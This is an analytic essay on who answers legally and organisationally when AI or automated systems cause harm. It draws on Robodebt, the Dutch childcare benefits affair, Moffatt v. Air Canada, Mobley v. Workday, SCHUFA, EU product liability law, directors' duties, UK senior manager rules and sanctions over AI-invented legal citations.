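The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its report of July 2023. Many people could have stopped it. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that basing debts on averaged income would need a change in the law, but the proposal to cabinet didn't mention this. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. She also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services, did nothing of substance when she learned of evidence that averaging was unlawful. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against debts based on averaging, but the department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors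 that people were being charged for debts they did not owe.

Robodebt involved no responsibility gap, since people with authority had the necessary information or could easily have asked for it. It is a weak test of Matthias's argument, which concerns machines that learn, but it shows that officials can talk about "the system" as though nobody controlled it, even when all it does is simple division.

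The inquiry put most of the blame on ministers and senior officials, so junior staff did not serve as the crumple zone in this case either. The scheme had taken staff out of the process, which left few people close enough to the decisions to be blamed for them. The harm fell on recipients. According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully raised at least 1.7 billion dollars of debts against about 433,000 people, and the commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

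The consequences for officials came slowly and were fairly light. Taxpayers funded the refunds and compensation. Campbell resigned from a later government post in July 2023. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times, but the commission could not sanction those who had left.

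### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly demanded that tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits, and treated many of them as fraudsters. From 2013 the authority used a simple kind of AI, a model that learned from earlier applications to predict which new ones were likely to contain errors, and staff checked those with the highest scores.

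One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the staff who checked a high-scoring application received no explanation of its score. They had the formal authority to clear an applicant but little information they could use to challenge the score.

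How much parents had to repay depended on how officials read the law, not on the model. Officials believed the law required them to reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small error, so a mother who had received 10,000 euros and could not prove she had paid 500 euros of her own share might have to return it all. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Human investigators also targeted entire childminding agencies, and stopped payments to families who used them before establishing that the families had done anything wrong.

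A parliamentary committee published its report on the affair, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. It found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. As in Australia, an insider had seen the problem. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a March 2017 memo that it had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

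Matthias's argument fits one part of this affair, because the staff who checked high-scoring applications could not have known why the model scored them highly, and nobody chose the weights it learned. But the authority chose to give the model information about nationality, and people made the rule that turned small errors into crushing debts. Spreading responsibility this widely has much the same result as a responsibility gap, because everyone involved can blame someone else.

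Elish's account also fits only partly, because the most visible consequences fell on people at the top. The government resigned in January 2021, although the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won an election two months later and stayed in office. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. For years the parents had been blamed for the government's mistakes, and some lost their homes. Elish's crumple zone is usually an operator, but in both affairs the people who were harmed were also the easiest to blame.

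A quarter of leaders in the Wharton survey would hold the risk team responsible. In both affairs, that would mean punishing people who were right. Government lawyers in Australia and Palmen in the Netherlands were doing the job of a risk team and gave sound warnings, but they lacked the power to stop the system.

### Does delegating to a machine reduce blame?

Executives and ministers usually delegate decisions that end up harming someone to a subordinate or a system, and experiments suggest that delegating can protect them from blame. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let one player either choose between a fair and an unfair split of money or leave the choice to a partner. The players who lost out could then pay to punish either of them. When the partner chose the unfair split, the losing players punished mainly the partner and punished the person who had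 delegated only lightly.

Delegating to a machine might protect someone less than delegating to a partner, because nobody can punish a machine. *Hiding Behind Machines* found leniency towards people who delegated to machines, which suggests the opposite. But that experiment covers one artificial task, and a company's board would know much more about why an executive had chosen a system.

Outsiders still blame people when an AI system makes a harmful decision. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies of such cases, with 1,153 participants in total. Participants put a lot of blame on both the developers and the users. How much they blamed the AI depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. Some refused to, while others blamed it as much as they blamed the people.

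Lima and colleagues found that simple explanations from the AI had no effect on blame, although some scholars hope that explanations will make it harder for the people behind a system to escape responsibility. But when an explanation revealed that the AI had discriminated, for example by race or gender, participants blamed developers and users more. So an organisation that publishes its system's reasons may not change who gets the blame unless those reasons reveal wrongdoing.

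Evidence from driving supports Elish more directly. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about crashes in which a human and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes. Participants blamed the human more. Delegation may therefore protect an executive who hands a task to a machine and steps away, while leaving the employee who supervises the machine open to blame.

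People may also feel less responsible themselves, though the evidence is mixed. Oliver Kirchkamp and Christina Strobel (2019), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, had people divide money jointly with either a computer or another person, and found no difference in how responsible or guilty they felt.

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) found that people were much less honest when they delegated a task to a machine. Participants could earn more by misreporting the roll of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported it themselves, but that fell to 12 to 16% when they could give a machine a general goal, such as maximising profit. When they had to write explicit rules for the machine, about three-quarters were honest, perhaps because it is harder to cheat when you have to spell it out.

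## How does the law divide liability between the deployer and the vendor?

A company can choose which of its managers has to explain an AI system's mistake, but the law determines whether the company, the vendor or both must compensate the people harmed. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that losses should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. That party will then take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

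### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The vendor of the baker's scoring system changed how it handled missing credit limits without telling the bank. Suppose this fault costs the bank's applicants 60,000 dollars a year in wrongly refused loans. The vendor could have caught it by testing the update, which would have cost 10,000. The bank can't see the formula, so it would have to check files by hand to catch the fault, at a cost of 80,000.

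If the vendor is liable, it spends 10,000 on tests to avoid paying 60,000 in compensation. Checks would cost the bank 80,000, so if the bank is liable, it pays the compensation instead and the wrongful refusals continue.

Now suppose the bank also makes a mistake of its own by never comparing the system's predictions with its own loan results, and the predictions are too pessimistic about its customers. This costs applicants another 30,000 dollars a year. The bank could fix this by spending 15,000 dollars to track its loans, but the vendor can't because it doesn't have the records. The table shows the yearly cost of each rule in dollars.

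| Who is liable | Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 0 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| The bank, for everything | The bank tracks its loans | 15,000 | 60,000 | 75,000 |
| The vendor, for everything | The vendor tests its updates | 10,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Each, for the harm it can prevent cheaply | Both | 25,000 | 0 | 25,000 |

Splitting liability works best here because each party can prevent faults the other can't. But a court would need to know which fault caused which refusal, and the baker knows only that the bank turned him down. Many legal systems therefore let a victim recover the full amount from any party that contributed to the harm, and leave the parties to settle their shares afterwards.

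A contract can undo a sensible division of liability. Suppose the law makes the vendor liable for its fault, but the bank has agreed to reimburse the vendor for any claims. The vendor then gains nothing by testing, and the bank would have to spend at least 80,000 to prevent the fault. The total cost rises from 25,000 to 75,000, the same as if the law had made the bank liable for everything.

The bank could avoid this by paying the vendor 10,000 to run the tests. But it would have to know about the risk, be able to check that the vendor ran the tests, and have enough bargaining power to change a standard contract. A large bank might manage this, but a small one probably couldn't.

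### Why the deployer usually answers first

Under vicarious liability, an employer is normally liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself was not careless. This broadly fits Calabresi's test, because the employer chooses, trains and supervises its staff. The employer is also more likely to be able to pay. If the loan officer negligently gives the baker false information and the baker loses money by relying on it, he will usually sue the bank.

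Courts treat a computer system as a tool, and a company is generally responsible for its tools. McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a law firm's commentary on a chatbot case, traces this principle through older decisions. In 1972, a US appeal court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. Courts in British Columbia and Hong Kong later reasoned that whoever uses a tool is ordinarily responsible for its results because the tool has no will.

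A company is liable for its employees' negligence. Software can't be negligent, so a person who sues over a bad result may have to show that the company itself was careless in choosing, checking or using the software.

### The airline and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline denied liability for what its chatbot had told a customer. Rivers decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

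Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website said that customers who had already travelled could still apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid 1,630 Canadian dollars for flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy, explained on a page the chatbot had linked to, ruled out applications made after travel.

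Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

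Rivers also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Calabresi's test supports the same conclusion, because the airline could check the chatbot's answers against its policy once, whereas each customer would have to do so separately. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

The case is well known but a weak precedent, because a small-claims decision does not bind other courts and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It relied on contract terms it never showed the tribunal, and gave no information about how the chatbot worked. As McCarthy Tétrault points out, the airline might have argued that it had trained and tested the chatbot carefully, or that its terms disclaimed liability for wrong answers.

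*Moffatt* also concerned information a chatbot gave directly to a customer, not a recommendation an employee used to make a decision. No vendor was a party to the case, so Rivers did not have to consider how an airline and the firm that built its chatbot should share a loss.

### When the vendor becomes the employer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a vendor can be liable for decisions its customers make. Workday sells software that employers use to process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and been rejected every time. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

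The federal laws Mobley relied on cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), issued in July, Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley did not plausibly allege that it found workers for employers. But the laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. If an employer hands a traditional function such as rejecting applicants to an outside firm, that firm can be liable for how it performs the function, whether it uses people or software.

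Most software does not make its vendor an agent. An employer could use a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discard everyone over 40, but the employer alone would decide whom to reject. Lin thought Workday's tools were different because they allegedly recommended some applicants and rejected others, rather than mechanically applying the employer's criteria.

Lin was also worried about a possible gap in the law. She imagined a vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know this. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so if the vendor were not their agent, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

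Under the ruling, the vendor can be sued as well as the employer, since employers can't escape liability by delegating hiring. This fits the economic test reasonably well, because the employer decides whether and how to use a screening tool, while the vendor is usually better placed to test it for bias.

Later rulings have mostly gone against Workday, according to the trade site HR Dive, Law360 (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*), and Maatman, Brown and Underwood, lawyers who follow the case (*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

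| Date | What Lin decided |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Workday can be liable as an agent if the allegations are true. Claims of intentional discrimination are dismissed |
| May 2025 | Other applicants aged 40 or over can join the age claim, on a preliminary basis |
| March 2026 | Federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees |
| June 2026 | Workday can be liable under California law for what it does from its headquarters there, even if the applicant and the job are elsewhere |
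| July 2026 | Workday can't appeal immediately against the ruling that applicants are protected |

Under the June 2026 ruling, Workday's liability in California does not depend on whether its customers are liable. Maatman and colleagues explain that a vendor there is liable for its own part in hiring, so the applicants do not first have to win a case against an employer.

None of these rulings establishes that Workday's tools discriminate. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that the tools disadvantage some groups, whether or not anyone intended it. Workday says its tools consider only job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

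### One lawsuit or thousands?

In September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to let them represent everyone the tools had screened. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, reports that their motion cites a gap in rejections of more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women.

These numbers measure how unlikely it is that a gap arose by chance, not how large the gap is. If 500,000 Black applicants and 500,000 others applied, and about 90% of both groups were rejected, a gap of only 1.1 percentage points between their rejection rates would be 18 standard deviations. Such a gap could still deprive thousands of people of an interview, but the number of standard deviations alone doesn't show that the tools treat applicants very differently, or that the tools caused the gap.

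Workday opposed the request in November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argued that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that the customer's recruiters decide whom to reject. It also argued that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people in the group.

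Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or no reply, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. If this is accurate, either outcome is poor evidence that AI was involved. But most job applications end in one of these ways, so the matching reports don't show that the two groups of employers rejected similar people at similar rates.

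The agent theory depends on how employers used the tools. A recruiter who reads every application and treats the score as one consideration still makes most of the decision, while one who opens only the applications at the top of the list in effect lets the tool reject everyone else. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so how far the theory applies may vary widely among them.

Lin is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, people in the age group could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Few might do so, because a case about complex software could cost more than one lost job is worth. A vendor could then pay very little even if it is legally liable.

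Applicants can also sue employers directly, but courts may not examine the AI in those cases either. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) reports that employers have won two recent cases without any ruling on whether they used AI. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

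### When a score counts as a decision

European judges have faced a similar question in data protection law. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to banks. A lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ, who asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in outline but withheld the details as a trade secret. OQ complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse, which declined to act, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court.

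Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only made a prediction and that the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

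The ruling rests on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The judges also worried about a gap like the one Lin described. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could ask the bank for an explanation it didn't have, while SCHUFA had the information but no duty to provide it.

A score's legal status can depend on what its users do. Suppose two banks buy the same score. The first refuses 98% of applicants with low scores, while the second examines their circumstances and refuses 60%. The score probably counts as a decision when the vendor supplies it to the first bank, but may not when the vendor supplies it to the second. The judges set no percentage threshold, and a vendor may not know how often its customers depart from its scores.

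The judgment does not ban credit scoring. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, if there are safeguards for the person affected. The judges left it to the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, according to National Law Review's *CJEU rules GDPR prohibition automated decision making applies credit scoring*.

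The GDPR allows people to claim compensation for harm caused by a breach, but OQ was not asking for damages. In February 2025, the same court held in a case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

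### Software as a product

The EU's Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, makes it easier to claim against a vendor when software injures someone. It replaces a 1985 law and expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's own computer or online. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless.

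Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends five times the right dose of a drug, a doctor accepts the recommendation, and the patient is injured. The patient can't inspect the software and may not know what went wrong. Under the directive, if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the vendor doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective.

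Even with disclosure, the system may be too complex for the patient to prove that it was defective, that the defect caused her harm, or both. If she shows that what she can't prove is likely, the court must presume it. The vendor can then try to disprove it.

Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when someone else's act also contributed to the damage. The patient could therefore claim the full amount from the vendor, even if the vendor argued that the doctor made the decision. The vendor could then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law.

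A better defence might be that a recommendation is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. An AI system is less like a newspaper when it calculates a dose for a particular patient, and a wrong dose could be evidence of a defect in the software. Courts have not yet settled when wrong advice from software makes the software a defective product.

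A deployer can also become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control. A hospital that retrained a vendor's system on its own patients' data might therefore take on some of the vendor's legal risk.

The directive would not help the baker. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. According to its preamble, purely financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. So it excludes the typical harms from lending and hiring systems, though people may have claims under other laws.

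The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states had until the same date to write it into national law. If a country is late, the patient can't sue the vendor under the directive, because a directive does not by itself give one private party rights against another. She can still ask the country's courts to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible.

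A second proposal, the European Commission's AI Liability Directive of September 2022, dealt with claims based on fault. It would have covered more kinds of harm, including discrimination, so it could have helped a rejected job applicant as well as an injured patient. Courts could have ordered both vendors and deployers to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases they would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output.

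In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October. The EU therefore strengthened claims against vendors for physical harm but left most claims against careless deployers to national law.

### What vendors promise and what they disclaim

Vendors and deployers can use contracts to move much of the loss between themselves, whatever the law provides. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 limited the company's total liability, with some exceptions, to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI promised to defend customers against claims that its services infringed intellectual property, and customers promised to cover OpenAI against claims arising from the applications they built with those services.

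These terms protected customers against a risk that OpenAI controlled, its choice of training data, but gave them little protection against bad recommendations. That is partly reasonable, because only the customer could know whether it was using the model to write birthday cards or assess loans. But customers couldn't prevent a fault in the underlying model, and under the cap a customer would bear most of any large loss the fault caused.

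A vendor may still take care when its liability is capped. In the credit-limit fault example, the vendor would pay 10,000 dollars for tests if its liability to the bank were capped at 20,000. If the cap were 5,000, skipping the tests would be cheaper, unless several customers could each make a claim. A vendor with hundreds of customers might therefore test thoroughly even if each contract had a low cap.

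Terms for consumers can be stricter. OpenAI's terms of use from the same period prohibited using output about a person to make decisions with a legal or material effect on them, such as whether to give them credit or a job. If the loan officer had pasted the baker's file into a chatbot through her personal account and followed its advice, she would have broken these terms, and her bank would have found it hard to blame OpenAI.

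None of these clauses binds the baker, who never agreed to them. He can bring any claim the law allows against the bank, which must then try to recover its loss from the vendor. The Product Liability Directive also forbids companies to limit their liability to injured people by contract. In joint guidance from June 2023, US banking regulators told banks that using an outside firm does not reduce their own legal duties.

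### Insurers step back

A deployer that can't recover its loss from the vendor might turn to its insurer, but insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury, property damage and some other wrongs such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It excludes claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI.

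The baker's bank uses a scoring system that predicts defaults and generates no text or images, so Verisk's exclusions would probably not affect it. But Berkley's wording could leave the bank uninsured for a claim about one officer's decision merely because she had seen a score first.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded AI risks. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions, so the filings show that insurers wanted the option but don't show how many customers lost cover.

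Insurers worry more about the same mistake happening at many companies than about one expensive mistake. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's error that led to thousands of claims at once. For example, a faulty update to a popular scoring system could affect applicants at every bank that uses it, rather than the few borrowers affected by a loan officer's misjudgement.

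Other insurers see AI risk as a business opportunity. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses caused by underperforming AI. Armilla assesses a system before covering it, which could help a small bank that can't test the software itself. But the Financial Times reported that the policy pays only if the system performs worse than it did at the outset, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. It might therefore never pay out for a scoring system that had been unfair to bakers from the start.

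## When are directors, senior managers and professionals personally answerable?

A bank can pass some of its losses to a vendor or an insurer, but some people are still personally answerable for decisions that an AI system influenced. Company directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, senior managers in British finance answer to regulators, and lawyers and doctors answer for the quality of their own work. How closely they must check the AI varies widely.

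### Directors and honest mistakes

Suppose the baker's bank is a Delaware company, as most large American companies are. Its board is considering buying a rival lender, and an AI system recommends the purchase. The board agrees, and the bank loses 200 million dollars.

Shareholders who sue the directors will probably lose because of the business judgment rule. Under this rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025) traces the presumption to a 1924 Delaware case. According to the State of Delaware's guide, courts step in only when directors have drastically departed from what a careful person in their position would do.

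Directors can lose this protection by failing to inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court ruled against the directors of Trans Union because of how they had approved the company's sale. They had decided in a two-hour meeting, after hearing a 20-minute talk from the chief executive and without seeing a valuation study. The deal may well have been a good one, since the price was 55 dollars a share and the stock had been trading at about 38.

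Delaware then allowed companies to excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many companies have done so. Directors who carelessly accept one AI recommendation will therefore seldom pay anything. But a company can't excuse disloyalty, which in Delaware includes acting in bad faith.

### Does AI output count as advice?

Section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The same protection applies when they rely on "any other person" whom they reasonably believe to be an expert and whom the company selected with reasonable care. If an investment banker's valuation of the rival lender turns out to be wrong, the directors can cite this section in their defence. Can they do so if the valuation came from an AI system?

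The best argument that directors can rely on AI output under section 141(e) is that it usually reaches the board through a person. If the bank's finance director runs the system, checks the result and presents it, the board is relying on her report, which the section plainly covers. The system's output might also count as one of the company's records. The section's purpose also supports protecting these directors, since it encourages boards to rely on experts (Uebler, 2020, *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*). If an AI system values lenders better than bankers do, it would be odd to protect only the directors who asked a banker.

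The main counterargument rests on the wording of the statutes. Delaware requires each director to be a "natural person", while its reliance section refers only to a "person". That term can include a consulting firm, but software is neither a human being nor a company. California's similar statute also lists only people, as JD Supra points out. In Australia, the equivalent defence covers information that a person gave or prepared, so raw AI output falls outside it, according to Better Boards' account of an analysis by Chief Justice Bell. Australian directors must also assess the advice independently, which is hard if nobody can explain how the system produced it.

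Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that courts defer to directors on the assumption that human beings exercised judgement under uncertainty. If an AI system in effect determined the outcome, there may be no judgement to defer to.

The argument from wording seems right for raw output, but it matters less because directors who can't use section 141(e) still have the business judgment rule. The system's output can be part of how they informed themselves, though they would have to show that they had reason to take it seriously, for example because they had asked how its past valuations turned out. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) similarly distinguishes good-faith reliance on competent experts from blind reliance.

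The finance director is in a weaker position. Section 141(e) refers only to members of the board and its committees, so if she pastes the AI's valuation into her slides without checking it, the section may protect the board members but not her.

### The duty to monitor

Directors also have a duty to oversee the company, known as the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 Delaware case. Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom* explains that in 2006 Delaware's Supreme Court set out two ways to breach it. Directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it.

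In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court allowed a claim against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The company allegedly had no board committee on food safety and no regular process for telling directors about it. By analogy, a bank that scores every borrower with AI should probably have a way to tell its board when the scores go wrong. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, directors must make a good-faith effort to have someone validate and supervise a machine learning model, but they don't need to understand how it works inside. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, observe that opaque systems make such monitoring harder.

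These claims usually fail because shareholders must show bad faith. The *Caremark* judge called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". But a successful claim establishes that the directors breached their duty of loyalty, so the company can't excuse them from paying. Directors therefore have more to fear from ignoring two years of warnings about an AI system than from following one bad recommendation.

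### Could it be a breach to ignore good AI advice?

Directors face little risk of personal liability for not buying an AI system. Fenwick's lawyers regard this as at worst a missed opportunity, for which the business judgment rule will generally protect them.

A board is less safe if it owns a good system and never looks at its output. Helleringer and Möslein connect AI with a stronger duty to be informed, and Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, expects directors to compare their decisions with the predictions of the company's AI. If the bank's system can value the rival lender in an hour at almost no cost, and its past valuations have been accurate, directors who don't ask for a valuation start to resemble Trans Union's directors.

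Directors who read the AI's advice and reject it for their own reasons satisfy the business judgment rule, even if the advice proves right. The exception is a warning that the company may be breaking the law. Suppose the bank's monitoring software shows that its scoring system refuses women more often than men with the same financial records. Directors who read this and do nothing risk a *Caremark* claim, because Delaware law does not protect a decision to let the company break the law for profit.

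Directors may have to consider AI advice, but they don't have to follow it. In practice, some may prefer to follow it because they expect a recorded AI recommendation against a purchase to look bad if the purchase fails. Shareholders can demand to see certain company records, and Akerman, a law firm, describes the board's record as both the plaintiffs' main weapon and the company's main shield.

In *Directors 'should be liable' for AI boardroom use*, Hinks (2026) reports that two Italian professors want European directors to lose their protection from liability unless they understand the AI's role in a decision and document why they relied on it. Directors would then have to justify agreeing with the AI as well as disagreeing with it.

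### Senior managers in British finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had dodged accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, created in response, has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019.

Under the regime, a firm allocates its most important functions to named people, whom regulators approve. Each has a statement of responsibilities that sets out what she is in charge of, as Curvestone AI's *The Senior Managers Regime and AI*, a software vendor's guide, explains. If something goes wrong in her area, she may have breached her duty of responsibility. Under section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has to prove three things:

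- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- she was responsible for managing the activity in which it did so;
- she did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

Suppose the baker's bank is British and breaks a rule because of the faulty update to its scoring system. The executive in charge of lending isn't automatically liable. She probably took reasonable steps if she required tests of every update, read the monthly refusal figures and acted when they jumped, but probably didn't if she bought the system and asked nothing further. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, warns that managers can't avoid responsibility simply by blaming the head of technology or risk.

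A case without AI suggests how regulators might treat reliance on a vendor. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform from another company in its group, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks alongside the FCA, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after finding that he had not done enough to make sure the supplier was ready. A manager who accepts a vendor's word that its AI works would take a similar risk.

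### How much checking is enough?

In September 2025 the FCA said it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. Parliament's Treasury Committee, which had begun an inquiry in February 2025, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) on 20 January 2026. It concluded that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were not doing enough about the risks of AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 what level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI might cause harm.

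The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, contains 20 short case studies but no new rules. Its scope includes tools that staff use to support their decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice* (2026). According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, senior managers should seek the information and expertise they need, and human oversight should be meaningful rather than a box-ticking exercise. The FCA found that some firms had deployed AI before deciding who could challenge its results. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that a firm should be able to explain who oversees its AI from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for it.

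David Rundle, a lawyer at the firm BCLP, said the publication does little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). For example, it gives executives no general rule on whether to test a scoring system monthly or yearly. But a single rule might be no better, since a system that decides thousands of loans a day needs more checking than one that drafts letters.

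The problem will grow as people make fewer of the decisions themselves. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the Mills Review, commissioned by the FCA's board and published in July 2026, describes the regime as generally robust where AI supports a human decision. But how "reasonable steps" applies to more autonomous systems is still an open question, according to CMS's *The Mills Review*.

The UK government wants to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping individual accountability (*Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*). A bill introduced in May 2026 would repeal detailed legal requirements for statements of responsibilities (Simmons & Simmons, *SMCR+ View*, 2026). If firms then write vaguer statements, regulators may find it harder to prove who was in charge of an AI system.

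### Lawyers who sign for invented cases

The rule for lawyers is much stricter. A lawyer who files a brief in an American federal court has to sign it. By signing, she certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that the law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her claims. She is responsible for that certification even if a junior colleague or a chatbot found the cases. The rule also fits Calabresi's test of who can prevent harm most easily, because she can look up a case in minutes, and otherwise her opponent and the judge would both have to.

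In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, the defendant's lawyer filed a brief in June 2025 that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. When Judge Katherine Failla asked him to explain, his reply contained another false citation. He admitted that he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review and had never checked the citations himself. In February 2026 Failla found that he had acted in bad faith and entered judgment against his client, and in October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

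Failla held that the lawyer would have broken Rule 11 even on his own account of events, because he submitted cases without reading them. She did not object to AI itself. The client suffered the heaviest penalty, although it had no obvious way of knowing about the problem, and it may now have to sue its lawyer.
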